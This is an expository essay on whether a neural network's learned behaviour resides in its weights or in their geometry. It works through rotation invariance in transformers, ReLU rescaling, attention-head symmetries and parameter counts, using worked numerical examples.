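# Whether a neural network's learned behaviour lies in its numerical weights or in their geometry

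## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections that reduce the network's errors on examples. Engineers then save the weights to a file. That file and a short description of how the weights fit together are enough to run the network elsewhere. Large language models, which are networks that predict and produce text, have billions of weights.

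Nobody wrote down what such a network has learned, so researchers have to find it, and they disagree about where it is. Some think it lies in the weights themselves. Others think the particular values matter little, because a suitable rotation can change almost all of them at once without changing any output. They place what the network learned in its geometry, meaning the distances, angles and other relations that the numbers describe. The question also matters outside computing. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that psychologists and neuroscientists also infer what a system computes from the geometry of its internal activity, which assumes that the geometry reflects the computation.

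### A network with two hidden units

In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) write a network as f(θ, x), where θ is all the weights and x is the input. With θ fixed, f maps inputs to outputs. The network's function is this map over every possible input, computed in exact arithmetic.

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, passes them through two hidden units, and returns one number, y:

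h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are the six multipliers: 1 and −1 into the first hidden unit, −1 and 1 into the second, and 1 and 1 from the hidden units to the output. Most networks also add an adjustable constant at each unit, called a bias, which counts among the weights. The biases here are zero. When each input is 0 or 1, y is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they agree. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR, and it is a standard exercise because a network without a hidden layer cannot compute it.

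An activation is a number the network computes for a given input. In the small network, the hidden activations are 1 and 0 for the input (1, 0), 0 and 1 for (0, 1), and both 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed. The list of activations at one place in the network, for one input, is the representation of that input there. *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a set of course notes by Bau (2024), gives the usual reason for studying the whole list. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart have argued since the 1980s that information is spread over many units, each of which helps encode many things. The small network's hidden layer maps (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same point, so a straight line can separate the two answers, which no straight line could do with the original inputs.

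Saying that two networks have the same function is a much stronger claim than saying that they pass the same test, because a network's function also covers inputs outside the task it learned. For example, a second network with hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and output y = h₁ − 2h₂ also solves XOR, but on the input (2, 0) it returns 0, while the original network returns 2. Training also produces such differences. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions, which fell into two families with different functions.

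### Readers, writers and the residual stream

Most of the argument about rotation concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a learned vector called its embedding. The small network fits this scheme if its vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, with the embeddings (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The two hidden units take the first two numbers of the vector as input and add their result to the third. For token B, the vector starts as (1, 0, 0) and becomes (1, 0, 1). The last step returns only the third number as the output.

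That running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the description of transformers in which each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. A weight matrix is a reader if it takes its input from a representation, and a writer if it adds its output to one. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) is a reader, and the matrix that carries h₁ and h₂ into the third place is a writer. A real transformer keeps one stream for every token, and its attention layers carry information between streams.

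Coordinate axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions form a privileged basis. The hidden layer has one because ReLU acts on each hidden activation separately. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) argue that the architecture gives the stream no such basis, because everything that enters or leaves it passes through a matrix that can mix the coordinates. Training may still favour some of the stream's axes. In a trained model with a stream of 1,280 numbers, they found a few coordinates with extremely large values, which they tentatively attributed to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its correction to each weight separately.

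### Changes of coordinates

An orthogonal transformation is a rotation or a reflection. It multiplies every vector by a matrix Q for which

QᵀQ = I,

where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector alone. The formula guarantees that lengths and angles survive. Both come from inner products, and the inner product of two transformed vectors is (Qh)ᵀ(Qg) = hᵀQᵀQg = hᵀg, the same as before. Take the hidden representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and turn them by 45 degrees: they become roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). All four numbers have changed, yet the vectors still stand at a right angle, about 1.41 apart.

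An invertible linear transformation is any linear change of coordinates that can be undone. Its matrix D has an inverse:

D⁻¹D = I.

Every orthogonal transformation Q is invertible, with Qᵀ as its inverse, but an invertible transformation D may also stretch and shear. If D doubles the first coordinate, (1, 0) moves to (2, 0) and its distance from (0, 1) grows to about 2.24. If D adds the second coordinate to the first, (0, 1) moves to (1, 1) and the right angle between the two vectors shrinks to 45 degrees. In both cases, no information is lost because D⁻¹ recovers the original vectors, and vectors that lay on a straight line still do.

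Changing a representation alone usually changes the output, but sometimes the weights on either side of it can compensate. In the small network, multiplying the weights into the first hidden unit by 3 makes them 3 and −3. This triples the unit's activation, since ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z). Reducing the unit's outgoing weight to 1/3 cancels this increase, so y stays the same for every input. A function-preserving transformation is a change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every x, where g·θ are the changed weights.

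### What "geometry" and "behaviour" can mean

Writers on this subject most often use "geometry" to mean representational geometry, the distances and angles among a network's representations of different inputs. Theiss and colleagues define it by the table HᵀH, where H has one column per input and each entry of the table is the inner product of two representations. For the small network and the four XOR inputs, the table has a 1 for (1, 0) paired with itself, a 1 for (0, 1) paired with itself, and zeros everywhere else. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), an essay from a company that studies the internals of AI models, collects findings that language models represent the months of the year as a loop and the years of history as a smooth curve. Such claims about shape are weaker than claims about distance, because a circle stretched by an invertible transformation is still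 a closed loop even though the distances around it have changed.

"Weight geometry" here means the lengths of weight vectors and the angles between them. Bau describes a well-known case from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper by Anthropic researchers and Martin Wattenberg. The paper's small networks compress many features into fewer hidden numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstruct the features as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature has its own column of W. When most features were active most of the time, training kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it kept more of them than there were dimensions, at angles other than 90 degrees, sometimes arranged like the corners of a regular solid. The weights in W affect the output only through WᵀW, the table of inner products among the columns, so in this model the weight geometry and the biases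 b fully determine the function. A column of W is also the representation of an input with only that feature switched on, so weight geometry and representational geometry coincide.

The geometry of a network's weights can differ from the geometry of its representations. In the XOR network, the weight vectors into the two hidden units, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), point in opposite directions, while the representations of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at a right angle.

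"Geometry" can also refer to the loss surface. The loss, or training error, is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. With six weights, each setting of the weights is a point in six-dimensional space, and the loss is the height of the surface at that point. The factor 3 in the rescaling above could have been any positive number, and as it varies, the weights trace a curve along which the loss stays the same. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such redundancy as the source of flat valleys in weight space. The loss surface is a geometry of possible networks, and the position of a valley does not directly measure how one network arranges its representations. Below, "geometry" on its own means representational geometry.

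In the narrow sense, a network's "behaviour" is the function it computes when its weights are frozen, meaning its outputs for all inputs in exact arithmetic. In a wider sense, it also includes what happens when someone rounds the weights or trains the network further. Computers store weights with limited precision, and engineers routinely quantise models, which means storing or computing with numbers rounded to a few bits, so that the models need less memory and computation to run.

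The original XOR network and the rescaled one behave identically in the narrow sense, but they behave differently once their weights are rounded to whole numbers. The original does not change, because its weights are already whole numbers. In the rescaled network, 1/3 becomes 0, so the first hidden unit loses its effect and the output on (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0. The two networks also respond differently to further training. If both take one small gradient step to raise the output on (1, 0), with the same step size and only the six weights free to move, the rescaled network's output rises about four and a half times as much. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) turns this kind of discrepancy into a test that varies the weights while holding the function fixed and checks whether a measurement stays the same.

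### The two positions

The case that learned behaviour lies in the weights starts from the file that stores a trained model. The weights are the only product of training in that file. Copying them copies everything the model can do, and altering them generally produces a different model. The file does not contain the network's representations, which appear only when someone runs the network on an input. The weights and the input together fully determine those representations, so whatever geometry they have is a consequence of the weights. A line of dialogue in Max Leiter's short story *They're Made Out of Weights* (2026) gives the popular version of this view: "The reasoning is the weights." Han and colleagues report a research programme that takes the idea literally, treating collections of trained weights as a kind of data from which other networks learn to predict a model's performance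 or to generate new weights. They write that the features a network takes as input describe data, whereas "weights describe the learners of data".

Defenders of geometry accept that the weights determine the function, but deny that the particular numbers are what training achieved. Moving the prime meridian would change every city's longitude but not the distances between cities. Similarly, a file of weights has to use some set of coordinates, and on this view the choice carries no information about what the network learned. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) compares this to a gauge in physics, a choice of description that makes no physical difference, and treats the rescaling of ReLU units as such a choice. A standard way to discard these choices in mathematics is to put all the weight settings connected by a given family of function-preserving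 transformations into one class, and study the classes. Goodfire also makes a claim about what the coordinates describe, which is that "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks", the form in which a network holds the information it computes with.

The map comparison is exact for rotations, which change every coordinate but preserve all distances. It is less exact for the rescaled XOR network, where tripling one activation increased the distance between the representations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) from about 1.41 to about 3.16 without changing the function. If everything that a function-preserving transformation can change is merely a choice of coordinates, then so is that distance. A defender of geometry therefore has to specify which relations count as what the network learned, and which transformations must leave them unchanged.

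## The argument from rotating the weights

The best-known argument that a network's learned behaviour lies in its geometry starts from rotation. coffeecat958433 gives an informal version in the blog post *Circuits are all you need (or how to look inside transformers)*, explaining that a language model's features are directions that run across many coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the coordinate system therefore leaves the model working as before, and coffeecat958433 concludes that "What matters is geometry".

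Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Some transformations change nearly every weight of a network and none of its outputs.
2. If every value can change while the behaviour stays the same, the particular values do not carry the behaviour.
3. What these transformations leave unchanged is the geometry.

Conclusion: the learned behaviour lies in the geometry.

This section uses "behaviour" in the narrow sense, meaning the function that the network computes with its weights frozen. For rotations of a transformer's residual stream, premise 1 is a theorem, proved below. "Which changes to the weights leave the outputs unchanged" considers which other transformations it holds for. "Whether individual weights still carry behaviour" tests premise 2, and "How networks with the same outputs differ under rounding and further training" tests it again using the wider sense of behaviour.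 Premise 3 is the most disputed. "Whether the outputs fix distances and angles" examines it mathematically, while "What separately trained networks have in common" and "Whether reshaping representations changes behaviour" cover experiments.

### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates and holds the vector h = (3, 4). A reader with the weights w = (2, 1) computes 2·3 + 1·4 = 10. Now take the matrix

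Q = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]],

which turns every vector anticlockwise by about 53 degrees. It sends h to

Qh = (0.6·3 − 0.8·4, 0.8·3 + 0.6·4) = (−1.4, 4.8).

If the reader's weights turn by the same angle, they become

Qw = (0.6·2 − 0.8·1, 0.8·2 + 0.6·1) = (0.4, 2.2).

All four numbers have changed, but the reader still computes 0.4·(−1.4) + 2.2·4.8 = −0.56 + 10.56 = 10. The length of h is also unchanged, since (−1.4)² + 4.8² = 25 = 3² + 4².

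The same cancellation works for any orthogonal matrix and any pair of vectors, because orthogonal transformations preserve inner products. A full reader is a matrix W whose rows are weight vectors like w. Turning every row by Q replaces W with WQᵀ, and the factor Qᵀ undoes the rotation of the stream before the original W acts. Engineers therefore say that they "counter-rotate" the readers, although each row turns in the same direction as h.

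### The proof for a transformer

A real transformer has many layers, each containing nonlinear operations and preceded by a normalisation step. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that the cancellation still occurs in such a network, and called this property computational invariance. The steps below follow a compact version of the proof by Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*.

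Let x be the stream vector of one token. A layer normalises x, multiplies the result by a reader W_in, applies a nonlinear operation σ, multiplies by a writer W_out, and adds the result back to x. In a feed-forward layer, σ acts on each number separately. In an attention layer, it combines numbers that the readers have computed for different tokens. Either way, the layer adds

F(x) = W_out σ(W_in N(x))

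to the stream, where N is the normalisation.

**Normalisation.** Llama and many other current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length, up to a constant factor:

N(x) = x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε).

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, d is the number of coordinates, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator depends on x only through its length, which a rotation does not change. Rotation and normalisation therefore commute, which means that applying them in either order gives the same vector, N(Qx) = QN(x).

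RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain after the division. The order of gains and rotations matters. With gains of 2 and 1, the vector (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), and rotating that gives (0.4, 7.2). Applying the same rotation first and then the gains gives (−2.8, 4.8). The proof therefore begins by moving the gains into the next reader. The reader (2, 1) becomes (4, 1), which gives 16 for (3, 4), the same result the old reader gave for (6, 4). This makes every gain 1 without changing the function.

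**The change to the weights.** Choose any orthogonal matrix Q of the same width as the stream, and make these replacements everywhere in the network:

- Each token's embedding e becomes Qe. If the model has learned position vectors, which tell it where in the text a token stands, they turn in the same way.
- Each writer W_out becomes QW_out, and any bias added after it turns by Q as well.
- Each reader W_in becomes W_inQᵀ. This includes the output matrix, or head, which converts the last stream vector into one score per token of the vocabulary.

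Biases that belong to the readers keep their values.

**Following the stream.** The embeddings have turned, so the stream starts as Qx instead of x. Normalisation yields QN(x). The first reader then computes W_inQᵀQN(x) = W_inN(x), exactly the numbers it computed in the original network. The operation σ receives the same input and returns the same output. The rotated writer turns that output into QF(x), and the addition gives

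Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)).

This is the original sum, rotated. The next layer therefore starts with a rotated vector, as the first did, and the same argument applies to every layer through the last. The head then cancels Q, so every score equals the original score. Since x was arbitrary, the two networks compute the same function.

As Thrash and colleagues point out, Q does not have to commute with σ. This matters because ReLU and similar operations treat each coordinate separately and would give different results on rotated numbers. But the reader removes the rotation before σ, and the writer puts it back afterwards.

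The two-dimensional example extends to a complete layer. The reader is still (2, 1), σ is ReLU, and there is now a writer (0.5, −1) and a head (1, 1). To keep the numbers simple, the example normalises by dividing by the exact length and omits the extra normalisation that a real transformer applies before the head.

| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 4) | (−1.4, 4.8) |
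| After normalisation | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.28, 0.96) |
| Reader | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Hidden activation | 2 | 2 |
| Writer | (0.5, −1) | (1.1, −0.2) |
| Added to the stream | (1, −2) | (2.2, −0.4) |
| Stream after the addition | (4, 2) | (0.8, 4.4) |
| Head | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) |
| Output | 6 | 6 |

In full-size models, a rotation changes almost every number in the file. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, write the theorem out matrix by matrix for a standard transformer. Each layer has six matrices that read from or write to the stream, and the token embeddings, the position vectors and the head add three more. A 12-layer model therefore has 75 such matrices, and a typical rotation alters every entry in them. The possible rotations form a continuous family, which for a stream of 1,280 numbers has 1,280 · 1,279 / 2 = 818,560 independent angles.

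### Why LayerNorm needs a conversion first

Older transformers such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, applies gains, and adds a learned offset. The proof fails because of the subtraction, which removes the part of the vector that points along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation moves that part to another direction, but LayerNorm still subtracts along the all-ones direction.

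For example, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 3.5, from each entry of the vector (3, 4), leaving (−0.5, 0.5), then divides by the standard deviation, 0.5, to give (−1, 1). The reader (2, 1) returns −1 on this output. The rotated vector (−1.4, 4.8) has mean 1.7 and standard deviation 3.1, so LayerNorm also turns it into (−1, 1). The rotated reader (0.4, 2.2) then returns 1.8 instead of −1.

Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by rewriting the network before they rotate it. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, multiplication by the matrix

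M = I − (1/d)**1 1**ᵀ,

where **1** is the column of d ones. Centring a sum gives the same result as centring its parts and then adding them. So instead of centring the stream at every normalisation, one can centre everything that goes into it: each embedding e becomes Me, each writer W_out becomes MW_out, and the writers' biases change likewise. The stream then always has mean zero, and subtracting the mean does nothing. What remains of LayerNorm is an RMSNorm with gains and an offset. The gains move into the next reader, as before, and the offset, multiplied by that reader, moves into its bias.

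In the example, the embedding (3, 4) becomes (−0.5, 0.5), and rotating it gives (−0.7, −0.1). Dividing by the root mean square, which is 0.5, gives (−1.4, −0.2). The rotated reader now returns 0.4·(−1.4) + 2.2·(−0.2) = −1, the correct value.

This conversion leaves the network's function unchanged, but it is not a rotation and can change distances. In a LayerNorm network, the vectors (3, 4) and (13, 14) lie about 14 apart in the stream. After centring, both are (−0.5, 0.5). The difference between them never affected the output, because LayerNorm removed it before any component could use it. Still, distances measured in the raw stream would differ between the two versions of the model. Anyone who argues that learned behaviour lies in the geometry therefore has to say whether the relevant distances are those before or after normalisation.

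LayerNorm thus treats one direction of the residual stream differently from the others, so the claim that the architecture treats all directions alike is not strictly true. Elhage and colleagues found a few extremely large coordinates in a trained model. They examined LayerNorm and limited numerical precision as possible causes of these and ruled out both.

### From a remark to an engineering tool

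The idea predates the theorem. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage and colleagues remarked that the residual stream has no privileged basis. A later summary of that paper, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, explains that one could therefore rotate the stream "and adjust the weights to compensate without changing behavior". According to the summary, the framework simplified away layer normalisation because neighbouring weights can approximately absorb it.

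*SliceGPT* replaced the earlier approximate claim with an exact one that includes normalisation. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2025), in *ProcrustesGPT*, credit *SliceGPT* with first observing the invariance. That seems right for the theorem, though the informal idea had circulated since 2021.

Ashkboos and colleagues used the theorem to make language models smaller. Their method runs sample text through a model and records the stream vectors. It then uses principal component analysis to find the rotation that aligns the coordinate axes with the directions in which these vectors are largest on average. After the rotation, the last coordinates are small on average, so the method deletes them along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Unlike the rotation, the deletion changes the model's output. After the researchers removed 25% in this way, with no further training,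 OPT 66B kept 99% of its average score on five question-answering and common-sense tests, Llama-2 70B kept 96%, and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 87%.

They had first planned to compare this with a simpler scheme, which deletes the rows or columns with the smallest weights without any rotation. Deleting just a few columns raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, into the thousands. By comparison, the 25% cut by slicing raised the perplexity of Llama-2 70B from 3.32 to 4.60. The two schemes also choose what to delete by different rules, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the rotation. It does show why an engineer would care about coordinates that have no influence on the function, because they determine which parts of the model one can remove with little harm to its predictions.

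Others have since used the theorem to compress and train models. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates models so that they lose little performance when their numbers are rounded to 4 bits. Grishina and colleagues search for rotations after which the weight matrices closely fit a compact formula. Gong and colleagues build a training algorithm around rotations and report that it trains language models 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficiently as AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The two compression methods depend directly on premise 1, because they need the rotated model to behave like the original before they compress it.

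*SliceGPT* deletes the directions in which the stream vectors are smallest, which keeps each vector as close as possible to its original position. Thrash and colleagues refined this method by also estimating how strongly the model's output reacts to a disturbance in each direction. Disturbances of the same size had different effects depending on their direction, and the estimate generally predicted which directions would do more damage. With 30% of the stream's coordinates removed, using the estimate to choose the deletions gave a Llama model with 3 billion weights a perplexity of 30.14, much better than the 57.17 for *SliceGPT* but still worse than the intact model's 11.76. Two points equally far from a given representation can therefore have very different effects on the rest of the network, and distances among representations are not enough to predict those effects without also knowing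 how the readers lie in relation to the representations.

### Rotations that break the network

Rotating a network's weights or embeddings can change what it does unless the rest of the network is adjusted to match. People often leave out this condition when they summarise the theorem. In the first example, rotating only the embedding turns it into (−1.4, 4.8), and the unchanged reader (2, 1) then returns 2 instead of 10.

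Turning only the reader changes the function, although the output for this input happens to stay the same, at 0.4·3 + 2.2·4 = 10. For the vector (1, 0), the original reader returns 2 and the turned one returns 0.4.

The blog post *mechanistic interpretability part 4* (2025) correctly says that the transformation must apply "consistently to all interacting weight matrices". Han and colleagues' survey makes a related distinction between invariances, which are changes that leave the function the same, and equivariances, which are changes that alter it predictably. Their entry for rotation describes a rotated set of neurons "with output changing accordingly". Such a rotation is an invariance only when other weights compensate for it.

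Gong and colleagues observe that the residual additions tie the whole network to a single rotation Q. If one writer used a different rotation R, the layer would add RF(x) to Qx, and the sum would generally not be a rotation of x + F(x). If a layer's output were so large that the old content of the stream hardly mattered, successive layers could use different rotations with little error.

*SliceGPT* uses different rotations for different layers because the directions that matter most change from layer to layer. It inserts an extra matrix into the path that carries the old stream vector to the addition, to convert from one layer's rotation to the next. The network still computes the same function, but the extra matrices require more computation. This changes the architecture as well as the weights, so it goes beyond what premise 1 describes.

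Gong and colleagues also measured what happens when the matching fails. They took a small transformer with about a million random weights, changed the weights in various ways, and recorded the largest resulting shift in its predictions for the next token:

- With RMSNorm and one shared rotation, there was essentially no shift, as the theorem requires.
- With LayerNorm in place of RMSNorm, and no conversion, the shift was very small.
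- When every matrix received its own random rotation, the shift was significant.
- When every matrix received its own random invertible transformation, the shift was much larger still.

The test used an untrained network with random weights, and randomly rotating a random matrix just produces another random matrix. A trained network depends on precise relations between its readers and writers, so unmatched rotations would probably do far more damage there than the test suggests. LayerNorm may have had little effect because subtracting the mean affects only one direction out of many, and no training had made that direction important.

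### From the theorem to the conclusion

In exact arithmetic, Premise 1 holds for transformers with RMSNorm, and for those with LayerNorm after the conversion. *QuaRot* adds the condition "assuming sufficient precision" because a computer rounds the rotated weights when it stores them.

The step to premise 2 is weaker than it looks. A bill of 10 pounds may consist of items at 3 and 7 pounds or at 4 and 6. Both prices can change while the total stays the same, but each still contributes to the total, since changing one alone would alter it. Similarly, the theorem proves that no particular list of numbers is necessary for a network's function. It leaves open whether a single weight within a given list makes a contribution that one can identify and remove.

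Premise 2 also applies to the stream vectors. Rotating the network changes their coordinates along with the weights, so by the same reasoning the coordinates do not carry the behaviour either. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) draws this conclusion for hidden representations in general. These depend on "the network plus a choice of parameterization", where "the network" means the function and the parameterisation is the particular set of weights that computes it. The blog post by coffeecat958433 lists direction among the things that matter, but a rotation changes the direction of a single vector while preserving the angle between two vectors that turn together.

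Premise 3 is true of rotations but incomplete. An orthogonal Q preserves all lengths and angles among stream vectors, among the rows of the readers, and among the columns of the writers. But a rotation of the stream also preserves some individual numbers. The hidden activation in the table above is 2 in both networks, and in a full transformer every activation between a reader and the following writer keeps its exact value. The product of a later reader with an earlier writer also stays the same, because W_inQᵀQW_out = W_inW_out. In the example, the product of the head and the writer is 1·0.5 + 1·(−1) = −0.5 before the rotation and (−0.2)·1.1 + 1.4·(−0.2) = −0.5 after it.

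Both sides can cite these products. A defender of the weights can say that the network's behaviour still depends on numbers, the entries of W_inW_out, which are computed by multiplying the stored weights. A defender of geometry can answer that each entry is an inner product between a reader's row and a writer's column, and so depends on the lengths of those vectors and the angle between them. Both descriptions are correct, so for rotations of the stream the dispute is partly about which name to use.

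The dispute becomes substantive once we include other function-preserving transformations, such as rescaling ReLU units. Admitting more transformations shows that more of the stored numbers are arbitrary, which strengthens premise 1. But the added transformations may also change distances and angles, which weakens premise 3. Theiss and colleagues define their subject as changes to the weights that "preserve function exactly while reshaping representational geometry". If such changes count, premise 2 applies to distances as well as weights, and the argument undermines its own conclusion.

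*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) compares the two cases in a small experiment. It records how the representations in the last hidden layer move during ten training runs on a parity task, each 100 updates long. One of its statistics, tortuosity, is the length of the representations' path divided by the distance between its start and end. The experiment then transforms the layer's 32 coordinates at every recorded step and adjusts the output weights to compensate. A rotation changed no output by more than 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, the size of ordinary rounding errors, and left the average tortuosity at 2.708. Rescaling each unit by its own factor between 0.5 and 2 preserved the outputs equally well, but the average path length fell from 2.729 to 2.595 and the average tortuosity rose to 2.772. The change is small because the factors were modest, but arbitrarily large factors would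 also preserve the outputs.

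## Which changes to the weights leave the outputs unchanged

The rotation theorem covers a transformer's residual stream. Other weight changes, inside the layers, also preserve the function, which is still what "behaviour" means here. Which changes do so depends on what the network does to a vector between one weight matrix and the next. Zhao and colleagues also discuss looser changes that preserve only the training error, or only the outputs on part of the data, but premise 1 requires changes that preserve the whole function.

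### Hidden units

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the result by W₂, with nothing in between. Any invertible matrix D can then enter the weights without affecting the output, because

(W₂D⁻¹)(DW₁) = W₂W₁.

A nonlinear operation σ between the two matrices removes most of this freedom. The change D now has to pass through σ, which means that some matrix E must satisfy

σ(Dz) = Eσ(z)

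for every vector z. The outgoing weights can then cancel E. Zhao and colleagues derive much of their catalogue from this condition, taking one type of σ at a time.

Rotations generally fail the condition when σ is ReLU. In the XOR network, the hidden units receive z = (1, −1) for the input (1, 0). ReLU turns this into (1, 0), and the outgoing weights (1, 1) give the output 1. Rotating the weights into and out of the hidden layer by 45 degrees changes z to (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the outgoing weights to (0, 1.41). The output is then 0·1.41 + 1.41·0 = 0. The rotated network also returns 0 for every other input, so it no longer computes XOR.

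ReLU units allow reordering and positive rescaling. Exchanging the two hidden units, together with the weights into and out of them, lists the same numbers in a different order. The earlier example with the factor 3 is a positive rescaling. Nothing else satisfies the condition. To prove this, let z be −1 in one place and 0 elsewhere. Then ReLU(z) is zero, so ReLU(Dz) must be zero too, and the corresponding column of D cannot contain a negative number. Next, suppose one row of D had two positive entries, in columns i and j. Let z be 1 in place i, −t in place j and 0 elsewhere, for a small positive t. The number this row produces would change with t, but ReLU(z) would not, because ReLU replaces −t with 0. So each row of D has exactly one positive entry and zeros elsewhere, which means D only reorders and rescales the units.

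Other operations permit different changes:

| Between the two matrices | Permitted changes of the hidden coordinates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering, positive rescaling of each unit |
| tanh | Reordering, flipping the sign of a unit |
| GELU or SiLU | Reordering |
| An operation that stretches the whole vector by a factor depending on its length | Any rotation or reflection |

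The function tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Doubling the incoming weights and bias while halving the outgoing weights generally changes the outputs. Such rescaling also generally changes the outputs of networks that use GELU or SiLU, smooth relatives of ReLU found in many language models.

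Llama and Qwen models use gated units, which restore some of the freedom to rescale weights. A gated unit has two incoming weight vectors, g and u, and its activation is SiLU(g·x) × (u·x). The second factor is linear, so multiplying u by any nonzero number and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. If the number is negative, the unit's activation changes sign on every input.

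Some changes need no compensating change elsewhere in the network. Batch normalisation, common in image models, divides each unit's incoming signal by its spread over a batch of inputs, so multiplying the weights before it by a positive number has no effect. The softmax operation, which turns a language model's scores into probabilities, gives the same result if the same amount is added to every score. Adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix therefore changes the scores but not the probabilities, so it preserves the network's function only if the probabilities are taken as the output.

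### Attention heads

An attention layer has several heads. Each head uses its own readers to compute a query, a key and a value for every token. It scores a pair of tokens by taking the inner product of one token's query with the other's key. Softmax turns the scores into proportions, and the head mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. A writer then adds the mixture to the stream.

The scores depend on queries and keys only through their inner products. If every key k becomes Ak, for an invertible matrix A, and every query q becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀq, all scores stay the same. For example, with q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), the score is 3 + 2 = 5. If A adds the second coordinate of the key to the first, the key becomes (4, 1) and the query becomes (1, 1), so the score is still 4 + 1 = 5. This A is a shear, so it also changes the angles between keys.

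Values allow the same freedom for another reason. They are mixed by a weighted sum, and applying a matrix before or after the sum gives the same result. If the value reader becomes AW_V and the head's writer becomes W_OA⁻¹, A⁻¹ and A cancel. Zhao and colleagues list both freedoms, along with the reordering of whole heads. They find the same pattern in low-rank adaptation, a lightweight method of further training that adds a product UV of two narrow matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Replacing U with UA⁻¹ and V with AV leaves that product unchanged.

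Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which greatly reduces the freedom of queries and keys. It splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. Each pair turns at its own rate. The score for two tokens at distance t is then q·R_tk, where R_t contains the turns for that distance. After the change of coordinates, it becomes

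(A⁻¹)ᵀq · R_tAk = q · A⁻¹R_tAk,

so A has to satisfy A⁻¹R_tA = R_t for every distance. The shear above does not. If the encoding turns the pair by 90 degrees, the key (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), and the original score is −1 + 6 = 5. The sheared key (4, 1) becomes (−1, 4), and its score with the query (1, 1) is 3.

Because the pairs turn at different rates, A cannot mix one pair with another. Within a pair, only a planar rotation, with or without rescaling, gives the same result whether applied before or after the turn. This leaves two free numbers per pair, so a head with 128 coordinates has 128 free numbers instead of 128² = 16,384. Rotary encoding does not act on the values, so they keep their full freedom.

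### How much of a model is free

We can count these changes for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, using its dimensions. Its stream has 4,096 numbers, and each of its 32 layers has 14,336 gated hidden units. Each layer also has 8 groups of heads, and the four query readers in a group share one key reader and one value reader. Each group therefore has to use one A for its keys and another for its values.

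| Change | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Rotating the residual stream | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 |
| Value coordinates within heads | 128² × 8 × 32 = 4,194,304 |
| Rescaling gated units | 14,336 × 32 = 458,752 |
| Moving gains between normalisations and readers | 4,096 × 65 = 266,240 |
| Query and key coordinates within heads | 128 × 8 × 32 = 32,768 |
| Total | 13,338,624 |

The rotations account for about 0.1% of the model's weights, and the total is about 0.17%. Reordering the hidden units adds no free numbers, because their order cannot change gradually. That order could still encode about 0.7 megabytes of arbitrary data in the 16-gigabyte file.

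A map with a thousand towns shows how so few free numbers can change every value. Locating the towns takes 2,000 coordinates, two for each town. Moving the origin and turning the axes changes all of them, but this takes only three numbers, two for the origin and one for the angle. The other 1,997 independent quantities describe how the towns lie relative to one another.

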